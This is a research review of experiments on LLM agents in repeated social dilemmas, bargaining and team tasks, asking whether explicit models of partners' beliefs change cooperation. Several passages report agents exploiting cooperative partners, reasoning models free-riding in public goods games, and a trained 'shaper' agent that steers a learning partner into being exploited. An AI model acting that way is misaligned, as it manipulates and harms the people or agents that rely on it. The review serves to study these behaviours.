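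These words don't show who was exploiting whom, because they were common both in games against the unconditional cooperator, which the model exploited, and in games against the random player, which could exploit the model by chance. Even so, the result suggests that an agent's stated beliefs are not enough to explain why it defected.

Every prompt told the model to think about its opponent, so the experiment has no baseline agent. It shows how beliefs and defection are related in one small model, but not whether the model would have cooperated more without considering its opponent. Comparing the model before and after reasoning doesn't settle this either, because the reasoning included calculating payoffs as well as identifying the opponent.

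### Turning the belief model on and off

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, introduced a simple way to make this comparison by asking GPT-4, then a leading model, to predict the other player's move before choosing its own in finitely repeated games. This changed how GPT-4 played. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they did this to fix a failure in a coordination game, where GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between two moves but didn't act on the prediction.

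Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested the same method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with a more elaborate belief model. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds, after which each further round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. Kang compared three agents:

- The baseline agent chose a move directly, with its usual reasoning switched off.
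- The predict-then-act agent first predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own.
- The planning agent inferred its partner's whole strategy, simulated how the game would continue under different plans, and followed the best one.

All three agents received the same description of a cooperative strategy, and the prompt encouraged them to expect their partner to follow it. If the partner exploits it, the strategy retaliates for three rounds and then cooperates again. Kang ran 20 games per agent and measured how often both players were cooperating as the strategy prescribed in rounds 190 to 200. In a second version, the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results as they played.

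| Agent | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned during play |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0% |
| Predict-then-act | 0% | 15% |
| Planning | 99.5% | 72.7% |

Predicting only a partner's next move did little or nothing to increase cooperation, because defecting still gives a higher payoff in the current round. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, agents that look only one move ahead eventually settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is joint defection. To see the benefit of cooperating, an agent must also predict how its partner will respond later.

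Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found this short-sighted calculation in the reasoning of another small model, Qwen3-8B. In a 30-round game with the same payoffs as the DeepSeek experiment, the model let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting earns more whatever the value of p, so the model defected, and its stated belief about the opponent did not affect the decision.

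Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, which are designed to earn more than their partner. With it, the gap grew to 80 points, and cooperation with generous opponents stayed high throughout. The reminder contained no new information about the opponents, so the model's earlier defection did not come only from misreading them.

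In Kang's experiment, the agent with the most elaborate belief model cooperated most, which is the opposite of what the exploitation view predicts. But that agent also planned ahead, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its beliefs. The prompt also gave it good reason to expect a cooperative partner that would punish exploitation. And because the baseline agents never followed the cooperative path, the experiment couldn't have shown a belief model reducing cooperation. Testing for that would require a baseline that cooperates at least some of the time and partners that an agent could exploit without penalty.

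*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a hint of how a belief model affects earnings. Its LLM agent has a theory-of-mind module that forms hypotheses about an opponent's strategy and tests them. The agent earned more than all the agents it was compared with in six versions of a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors, where one player wins at the other's expense. But in one version of a prisoner's dilemma played on a map, it averaged 40.6 points, against 57.9 for a simpler LLM agent called ReAct. The margins of error are about 13 points for each agent, so the difference could be due to chance. The scores measure reward, which an agent can earn by exploiting a partner as well as by cooperating.

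### Free-riding by reasoning models

Other experiments on LLMs in social dilemmas vary how much the model reasons, how much memory it has, what information it gets about its partner's reputation, or how it is trained. None of these is a model of the partner's beliefs, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about how mentalizing affects cooperation. An agent can reason at length about payoffs without considering its partner's beliefs, and it can store a long record without drawing conclusions from it.

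Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, varied the type of model. They had seven copies of the same LLM play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. Agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and one without this option. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, but everyone ended the round 12 tokens better off if they all contributed everything than if nobody contributed.

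The models all date from 2024 or early 2025. In this table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
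| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the others had usually contributed around 10 tokens and that it should therefore contribute nothing. Contributing nothing would have earned more in that round whatever the others did, so the prediction that they would contribute may have made no difference, even though the agent seems to exploit them.

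The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, including their size and training, so the fairest comparison is between the three settings of o3-mini. Average contributions across those settings rose with reasoning effort. This conflicts with the paper's title, though the high-effort setting also produced the most free-riding, and the researchers could afford only one run of it. The results therefore show that some early reasoning models cooperated poorly, but not that reasoning was the cause.

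The distinction is also less clear among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four one-shot social dilemmas. All the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated. The instructions may partly explain the high rate of defection, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no explicit goal.

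### When agents remember more

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record of past rounds often reduces cooperation, even though more memory should help an agent identify its partner's strategy. The DeepSeek model, for example, might have recognised tit-for-tat more often if it had seen the early rounds, before both players were stuck defecting.

They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played one of four repeated social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, making 28 combinations of model and game. In 18 of these, cooperation declined as the record grew longer. The other 10 stayed at 95 percent or more. These examples show how widely the results varied:

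| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time when they had a record of at least one round, so most of the decline came from the other games.

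Liu and colleagues then replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the record had reduced cooperation, not its length. A single defection stays visible for many rounds, and each retaliation adds another. Similarly, the DeepSeek model's own defections made a tit-for-tat partner look like one that always defects.

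Agents with a long record cooperated less than the short-record agents they played against, by 28 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout. They may have drawn pessimistic conclusions about their partners, but they may also have continued the pattern in the record. By word count, suspicious language in the agents' reasoning stayed about as common as the record grew, while talk of trust and cooperation declined. This suggests that the agents lost sight of the benefits of cooperating more than they came to see their partners as enemies.

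Asking models to decide without writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 7 percent with it. Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model, so this result is not typical. Reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. After the researchers trained another model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games.

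This supports the idea that looking ahead protects cooperation, as in Kang's experiment. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. The games pair it with copies of itself, so they can't show whether it would stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it.

### What agents do with a reputation

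An agent can use a new partner's reputation to predict how that partner will act. Tewolde and colleagues compared two kinds of reputation information. In the simple version, agents changed partners every round and saw what their new partner had done in its last three rounds. In the higher-order version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

The extra information should help an agent interpret a defection. If Ben defected on someone who usually cooperates, he may be selfish, but if he defected on a known cheat, he may have been punishing them. The Bayesian Reciprocator makes a similar distinction when it considers what its partner knew at the time.

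Tewolde and colleagues scored the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. Agents scored 0.07 with no help, 0.32 with simple reputations and 0.23 with higher-order reputations. The extra information in higher-order reputations seems to have made the agents slightly worse off, but the reported uncertainty in each of these two scores is larger than the gap between them. Agents that played repeatedly with the same partner scored much higher, at 0.59.

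Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a good reputation did not reliably lead to cooperation. In the reputation games, agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of their explanations. Some agents may have defected to protect themselves from partners they didn't trust, rather than to exploit partners they expected to cooperate.

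In one-shot games run by Jung and colleagues, a partner's good reputation raised cooperation, especially among reasoning models. But when the prompt said that nobody would learn what the agent had done, these models sometimes defected more on partners with the highest possible reputation score than on those one point below. This would fit exploitation, since the agent expects cooperation and has no reputation to lose. However, the irregularity is small and occurs at one end of the scale, and the researchers describe it only as a tendency.

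### Training an agent to influence its partner

People can exploit a partner by shaping what the partner expects, as the investors in the trust game seemed to do when they built up trust and then withdrew. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained LLM agents to do something similar to a partner that was still learning. Both agents ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a very small model, and chose moves without written reasoning.

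The partner, an ordinary learner, adjusted its behaviour after every 20-round game to earn more points. The other agent, the "shaper", adjusted only after five such games and saw a running count of what had happened in all of them. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that changed how its partner would play later. The researchers compared these pairs with pairs of ordinary learners:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
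|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's payoffs changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. Early in training, it sharply reduced its cooperation, then maintained some for a while so that the partner would keep cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. The partner ended up with 0.10 points per round, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting.

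In the stag hunt, the same method helped both agents. Pairs of ordinary learners usually hunted hare, while the shaper led its partner to hunt stag. In the third game, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most when both players cooperated. Its partner still had a reason to defect, but the shaper taught it to cooperate, and both earned far more than two ordinary learners did.

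The shaper influenced its partner in the same way in all three games, and whether it exploited or cooperated depended on what it stood to gain. This fits Ridinger and McBride's view of mentalizing in people. However, the shaper learned by trial and error and never stated a belief about its partner, so an LLM agent can become very good at exploitation without an explicit belief model.

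## LLM teams with and without explicit belief models

A team of LLM agents with an explicit belief model may outperform a baseline team for reasons unrelated to mentalizing. A belief model usually comes with other additions, such as a place to keep notes and an extra reasoning step, which might improve teamwork even if the agents wrote nothing about their partners.

In an early study, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) found two recurring failures in teams of LLM agents and reduced them by giving each agent a written "belief state". The belief state recorded only what the agent itself knew about the world, and the researchers left tracking teammates' knowledge to future work. The improvement therefore came from better notes about the task, not from mentalizing. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind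 and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, nevertheless cite the study as showing that theory of mind improves collaboration.

### Who should know what

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, tested belief models on deciding what to tell whom, a problem that seems to call for them. They used GPT-5.2 to write 160 workplace scenarios, which people then reviewed. Each scenario has three to five agents, all running on the same LLM, and each agent starts with facts the others lack. The agent may share some of these facts with everyone, should send some only by private message, and must keep the rest secret.

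In one scenario, a manager, an HR officer and a finance officer plan a round of layoffs. The manager needs to know the earliest date the rules allow. The HR officer knows the rules but must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

The agents in a scenario share an overall goal, so the scenario is not a social dilemma. But their interests don't fully align, because each agent's objective contains hints that encourage it to probe for the others' secrets.

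YS and colleagues compared four kinds of agent:

- The baseline agent had a neutral prompt telling it to pursue its objective and use private messages for sensitive facts.
- The checklist agent also reviewed its progress, what to share, which channel to use and whether it was about to leak a secret. It did not have to consider what the others were thinking.
- The coached agent received advice before each turn from a second call to the same LLM, which analysed what the others wanted and believed. The coach started afresh every time.
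- The belief-state agent kept a lasting record of the others and updated it as new messages arrived.

For each colleague, the record listed what that colleague knew, didn't know, wanted, and thought about the agent (a second-order belief). The record also tracked which facts the agent had shared and which it still needed, up to ten notable events, and up to five attempts by others to extract secrets.

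Another copy of GPT-5.2 scored the conversations on four things: sharing the right facts with the right people, asking the right people for missing facts, getting those facts quickly, and keeping secrets. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of the four, so an agent that fails completely at any one gets 0.

| Model | Baseline | Checklist | Coach | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
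| GPT-4o | 0.153 | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.402 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.379 | 0.446 | 0.484 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.196 | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.397 | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5 | 0.526 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.289 | 0.302 |

The belief state raised every model's score, by 0.14 on average. The checklist, which structured the agents' reasoning but ignored the others' beliefs, raised scores by 0.06, less than half as much. In scenario-by-scenario comparisons, the belief-state agents beat the baseline 72 percent of the time and the checklist agents 61 percent of the time.

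Agents that shared more did not generally leak more private information. With the belief state, GPT-4o's score for sharing rose from 0.44 to 0.54, while its rate of serious privacy violations fell from 9.2 to 2.7 percent. GPT-5 was an exception on privacy, since its violation rate fell only slightly with the belief state (8.1 to 7.6 percent) but dropped to 3.8 percent with the checklist.

The scoring seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Two of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-5.2's scoring decisions and found 95 percent of them correct, though only 82 percent of those about privacy violations were. Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged a sample of the conversations and ranked the combinations of model and method almost the same way as GPT-5.2.

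All the agents were poor at asking questions. In 80 percent of the cases where an agent failed to request a fact properly, it had never asked at all. GPT-5 with the coach scored 0.29 for asking, while people who acted out five of the scenarios scored 0.78. The people were slower than GPT-5 but revealed no secrets, and they scored 0.84 overall. Evidently, a belief model isn't enough to make an agent ask for the facts it needs, even when its notes list them.

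The comparison with the baseline is also flawed, because the coached and belief-state agents had instructions to share actively, ask for what they needed and avoid excessive caution. Some of their advantage may come from that encouragement. That encouragement could matter most for GPT-4o, whose agents sent an average of only 11 messages in 18 rounds.

### A notepad without beliefs about others

YS and colleagues therefore ran a placebo. The self-focused agent kept a record with the same structure, the same length limit and the same schedule of updates. It also kept the list of facts shared and needed, the notable events and the log of privacy risks. In place of beliefs about colleagues, it wrote down its own next actions, anything blocking its progress, and its strategy for the conversation. They ran this version only with GPT-4o:

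| | Baseline | Self-focused record | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the right facts | 0.438 | 0.472 | 0.542 |
| Asking the right people | 0.153 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Speed | 0.159 | 0.315 | 0.447 |
| Privacy violations (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Overall score | 0.153 | 0.329 | 0.402 |

The belief state raised the overall score by 0.249. The self-focused record, which has no written beliefs about colleagues, raised it by 0.176, or about 71 percent as much. The beliefs therefore account for about 29 percent of the gain, or 27 percent if the baseline score is 0.133, as the paper reports elsewhere. YS and colleagues describe the contribution of beliefs as a 22 percent improvement because they compare the belief state's score of 0.402 with the self-focused record's 0.329.

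Beliefs about others account for about two-thirds of the improvement in sharing and in privacy, and a little under half of the improvement in speed. The sharing and privacy results make sense, because an agent has to know what its colleagues already know in order to tell them something useful, and has to notice what they want in order to protect a secret. The self-focused record worked better for asking questions. An agent that has just written down its next two or three actions may be more likely to carry one out, and asking a question is often the obvious next action.

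This placebo includes a plan, which is useful in itself, so the test measures what beliefs add beyond planning. Beliefs might add more when compared with a notepad of irrelevant text. The self-focused agent also logged attempts to extract its secrets, which requires some thought about what others want. Both points suggest that 29 percent could be too low. However, GPT-4o gained more from the belief state than any other model, so beliefs may contribute less in other models. YS and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

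### When the predictions are wrong

A belief model guides an agent well only if its beliefs are reasonably accurate. Kostka and Chudziak tested five models in a common-interest task where the accuracy of beliefs varied. Three agents supply a small city, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. Each of three districts uses up 10 units of each resource per turn. A district's health starts at 100 and falls by 5 when a resource drops below 20 units, or by 10 when it drops below 10. The agents collect supplies from a fourth district and have up to seven turns each.

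Kostka and Chudziak ran four versions. The baseline agents had no belief section. A second group wrote down what the others would probably do. A third wrote "internal beliefs" about the state of the city, and a logic program checked these for contradictions. The fourth group did both. The measure was the districts' median health at the end, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | Final health of the districts |
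|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High in all four versions, with narrow intervals |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High, with intervals that largely overlap GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4o-mini | Usually between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but uneven |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Low throughout, though better with both kinds of belief |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best with beliefs about partners alone, and worse when internal beliefs were added |

The stronger models sometimes coordinated better because they predicted their partners correctly, while the weaker ones often acted on wrong predictions. Yet two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, improved most clearly with beliefs about their partners. False predictions therefore caused some failures but didn't make the belief model harmful on balance. Kostka and Chudziak don't report how often each model predicted wrongly, and they ran no significance tests, so some of the differences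 between models could be due to chance.

The task may also have left little need for a belief model. Agents posted their planned actions in a shared memory, so partners could read each other's plans instead of guessing them. Each agent also carried a different resource, so the food agent, for example, could often do its job just by going where food was short.

Another way to deal with false beliefs is to test them before relying on them. The agent in *Hypothetical Minds*, a 2024 system built on GPT-4, does this by giving each of its hypotheses about another player a value V, which changes after each prediction of that player's behaviour:

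new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.76. One wrong prediction then disqualifies the hypothesis, because even a perfect record with V at 1 would fall to 0.4. Until a hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses the most recent one.

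The researchers removed parts of this system one at a time in a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors. A version that did all its reasoning about the opponent in a single call did worst. Separating the steps helped, and testing the hypotheses helped further, bringing average rewards above 10 against every type of opponent. GPT-4 only sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone. Another version kept the testing but dropped the prompts about the opponent's mind. It did well against opponents that adapted but struggled against those that always played the same way.

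Adding hypotheses helped up to about three, made little difference after that, and may have hurt beyond five. The games that used the most computation also tended to go worse, mainly because an agent that hasn't found a good hypothesis has to keep generating and checking new ones.

These tests show that checking beliefs helps an agent beat an opponent. The evidence on cooperation comes from a common-interest cooking task, in which the full agent earned more than an otherwise identical planner without the theory-of-mind module. The advantage was much clearer with partners who did their share of the work than with one who did almost nothing. A useful partner gives the agent something to predict and adjust to. However, the module also made several extra LLM calls, and the cooking experiment had no placebo condition to control for them.

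### Ten agents and a hidden number

Agents can't always predict one another accurately, because they may have no way of observing each other. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied an extreme case in which ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

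If all ten agents think alike, they raise and lower their numbers together. Their total is then always a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 47. To succeed, some agents must change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

Riedl used GPT-4.1 for the main experiments and compared three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and how their actions could affect the group.

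To measure coordination, Riedl asked how much the agents' current guesses reveal about the group's next error. One of the measures is

G = (information from three agents together) − (information from the best pair).

If G is positive, the three agents' guesses together contain information about the group's future that no two of them provide. Riedl then shuffled the data to test whether such patterns depended on which agent made each guess or when.

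Groups that saw only the rules had strong patterns over time but little alignment between agents. Personas made the agents consistently different, so that some regularly guessed lower than others. These differences complemented each other in reaching the target only with the added instruction. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when agents are both different and aligned. This links success to a pattern of coordination, but does not show how much the prompt itself raised the success rate.

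The agents given the instruction also already had personas, so the experiment can't show what the instruction would do for identical agents. Mu and colleagues' A-or-B game suggests that it might do little, since copies of one agent tend to make the same prediction and adjustment. A persona gives each agent a reason to respond differently. Because the instruction also mentioned the effect on the group, some of the benefit may come from reminding agents of the common goal. A placebo prompt with only that reminder would separate its effect from that of thinking about the other agents.

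### Partners with different interests

In all the tasks where teamwork improved, better predictions gave agents little reason to harm a teammate. Akata and colleagues used the same prompt in two games, one where predicting the partner should help both players and one where it could help a player exploit the other. In the 2025 published version of their study, 195 people played ten rounds of each game with GPT-4. With some, GPT-4 chose its moves directly, and with the rest it first predicted the person's move.

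In the coordination game, players earn points only if they pick the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other option reverses this. Against the program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 without the predict-then-act prompt kept choosing the option worth 10 points to it. It earned 10 points every two rounds, when taking turns would have earned it 17. With the prompt, it began taking turns in the fifth round.

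The prompt also significantly raised people's average scores in the coordination game (estimated effect 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players made matching choices more often.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people's scores hardly changed (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51), and mutual cooperation rose by a small but statistically significant amount. So the prompt did not make GPT-4 more exploitative on average. People were also more likely to think they had played with a human when GPT-4 used the prompt, which may have made them more cooperative.

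In a simpler test, GPT-4's cooperation depended on what it was led to believe about its partner. Akata and colleagues told it that its partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 then defected throughout, using an accurate first-order belief to exploit its partner and earn 10 points a round instead of 8. When they instead told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it had an innocent explanation for a defection and began to forgive and cooperate again.

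*Hypothetical Minds* gives some evidence that a belief model can also support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's agent earned more than any other system tested with tit-for-tat partners, which the small DeepSeek model often mistook for defectors. It cooperated more consistently and forgave enough to avoid long runs of retaliation. With two other partners that started by defecting, it defected until they began to cooperate conditionally, then cooperated too. Across all ten types of partner, it earned more than any other LLM agent, but it was the best of all the systems with only five of those types. Each result is an average of only five games.

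In bargaining, both sides want a deal, but each wants the larger share. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. One agent proposed how to split $10, and the other accepted or refused. In this version, a refusal led to a new offer, and both got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds.

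The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They call these attitudes "prosocial beliefs", although the attitudes describe what an agent wants, not what it thinks about its partner. They then varied the type of reasoning the agents used and measured how far each agent's behaviour was from what they expected of a person with the same attitude. The table shows the effect of each type of reasoning compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

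| Reasoning before acting | Distance from the norm, opening offers (lower is better) | Distance from the norm, accepted offers (lower is better) | Distance from the norm, refused offers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.14* | +0.26* | −0.39* |
| About the agent's own aims | −0.12* | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| About the other agent | −0.16* | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| About both | −0.14* | −0.25* | −0.21* |

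Reasoning about the agent's own aims is a rough control for reasoning about the other agent. For opening offers, reasoning about the other agent did only 0.04 better than this control and 0.02 better than no reasoning. For accepted offers, it did worse than the control. When Yadav and colleagues allowed for similarities between related games, most of the effects of reasoning disappeared, but the effects of the assigned attitudes largely remained.

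The score also doesn't measure cooperation, because a greedy agent gets a perfect score by demanding at least 70 percent of the money. A method that made greedy agents greedier could therefore count as an improvement. On average, the greedy agents settled for 60 to 64 percent. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to be cooperative keeps them from demanding more, but they did not test models without that training.

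A placebo matters even more in social dilemmas, where reasoning itself may make an agent less cooperative. Like Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less. Their paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, covered six games about cooperation and punishment. If an agent with a belief model defects more than its baseline, the cause could be the extra reasoning rather than the agent's beliefs about its partner.

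### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in so many ways that their results can't be lined up on a single scale. This table sets out the differences that matter most:

| Study | Goals | Accuracy of the beliefs | Closest thing to a placebo | Effect of the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YS and colleagues | Mostly shared, with secrets | Not measured | Self-focused record, GPT-4o only | Better overall scores in all six models |
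| Kostka and Chudziak | Shared | Often poor in weaker models | Internal beliefs, with an added logic check | Inconsistent |
| Riedl | Shared | Agents never saw others' guesses | Personas alone | More complementary roles |
| *Hypothetical Minds* | Shared, opposed or mixed | Tested during play | Hypothesis testing without prompts about minds, in one game | Better in cooking and rock-paper-scissors, mixed in the prisoner's dilemma |
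| Akata and colleagues | Partly shared or conflicting | Good after a few rounds in the coordination game | None | Better coordination, slightly more cooperation |
| Yadav and colleagues | Conflicting over the split | Not measured | Reasoning about own aims | Small and mostly not robust |

The best-supported difference is between types of game, because Akata and colleagues held the model, the prompt and the players constant. Having GPT-4 predict its partner clearly improved people's scores in the game where both players needed to match, but did little for them in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 was already so unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma that its cooperation had limited room to fall, so the result doesn't show whether belief models reduce cooperation when interests conflict.

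The evidence on accuracy is more indirect. The tests in *Hypothetical Minds* support checking a belief before acting on it, but only in a competitive game. GPT-4's play without the prompt in the coordination game also shows that accuracy alone is not enough.

It is much less clear whether stronger models benefit more. YS and colleagues say that weaker models gain the most, and among OpenAI's models the gain from the belief state shrinks from 0.25 for GPT-4o to 0.11 for GPT-5-nano and 0.08 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored well below humans, so it had room to improve. But DeepSeek-R1 started with a low score and gained the least. Its conversations usually ended after two or three rounds, and it often failed to follow the required message format, so understanding the other agents better could hardly have helped. In Kostka and Chudziak's task, weaker models had more to gain from a belief model but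 were also more likely to fill it with mistakes.

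## From laboratory games to LLM teams at work

A company that runs LLM agents as a team needs to know how they will behave on a long job, where they share files, a budget and a deadline. Most of the evidence comes from people or LLMs playing short games. That evidence is useful to the company only if those who play the games well also work well in a team, and if LLM agents act on their beliefs much as people do.

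### Do games predict teamwork?

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compares how 41 open-weight models played six repeated games with how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports. For each report, a first small team prepared the data, a second built a statistical model, a third evaluated it and a fourth wrote up the results. The four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10.

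GPT-5.4-mini scored each report from 0 to 1 on three outcomes. Accuracy meant reporting the key findings, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. Quality meant signs of good practice, such as specific numbers and statistical tests. Completeness was the share of seven required sections that had real content.

Kumar and colleagues report regression coefficients. Each one is the change in a score when a model's behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher. The regression controls for the other games, three ability benchmarks (following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics), model size, whether the model is a reasoning version, and working conditions such as budget and team size. The coefficient in brackets is not clearly different from zero.

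| Game | Behaviour measured | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | Effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: whatever players leave is tripled and shared | Amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | (+0.043) |
| Common pool with penalties for taking too much | Amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: the group must reach a target or may lose its savings | Contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
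| Team production: one idle worker ruins the team's output | Amount taken to do the work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods | Contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

How models play the games is related to how they work in teams, but more cooperative models did not generally write better reports. The cooperative behaviour is clear in the weakest-link, public goods and two common-pool games. Of the 12 coefficients for these games, four link cooperation to a better score and seven to a worse one.

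Kumar and colleagues give most weight to team production, the only game whose coefficients are negative for all three outcomes. They conclude that models that use up shared resources make poor teammates. But workers in this game have to take some of the shared resources to do their job. If all ten workers take 6 units, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54, just above the 50 it needs. If they all take 5, each team produces only 23 and everyone fails. Taking more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that, so we can't tell from a model's average take whether it is cooperative or wasteful.

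The margins of error are also probably too narrow. The 3,473 observations come from only 41 models, each with one set of game results. The regression for the reports has no term for differences between models that the controls miss, although the analysis of the games includes one.

In the games, a theory-of-mind prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the best outcome for the group, on a scale where 1 is the distance between that outcome and self-interested play. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no clear effect, so extra reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In the science teams, the theory-of-mind prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may understand their partners but fail to use that understanding in a complicated job.

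### Stating a belief and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict a partner "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to one "functional" theory of mind. They had older open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that never changed its move. Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, predicted that move correctly 97 percent of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored 0.05 points a round below perfect. It scored 0.54 below instead, and random play would score 1 point below.

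An explicit belief model writes the prediction into the prompt. This didn't help Mixtral, which fell 0.64 short with the prediction in its prompt. Llama 3 70B fell 0.24 short even when the prompt gave it the opponent's actual next move. A simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the payoffs or the opponent fell only 0.08 short.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that correctly predicts its partner's move but fails to use that prediction can look generous. Riemer and colleagues used partners that always made the same move, so the best reply was always to defect. Llama 3 lost about 0.8 points a round by cooperating, even with correct information about the partner's next move. Its loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.25 points when the researchers removed either the payoffs or the history of play from the prompt. A belief may therefore have less influence on an agent's move when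 the prompt contains a lot of other material.

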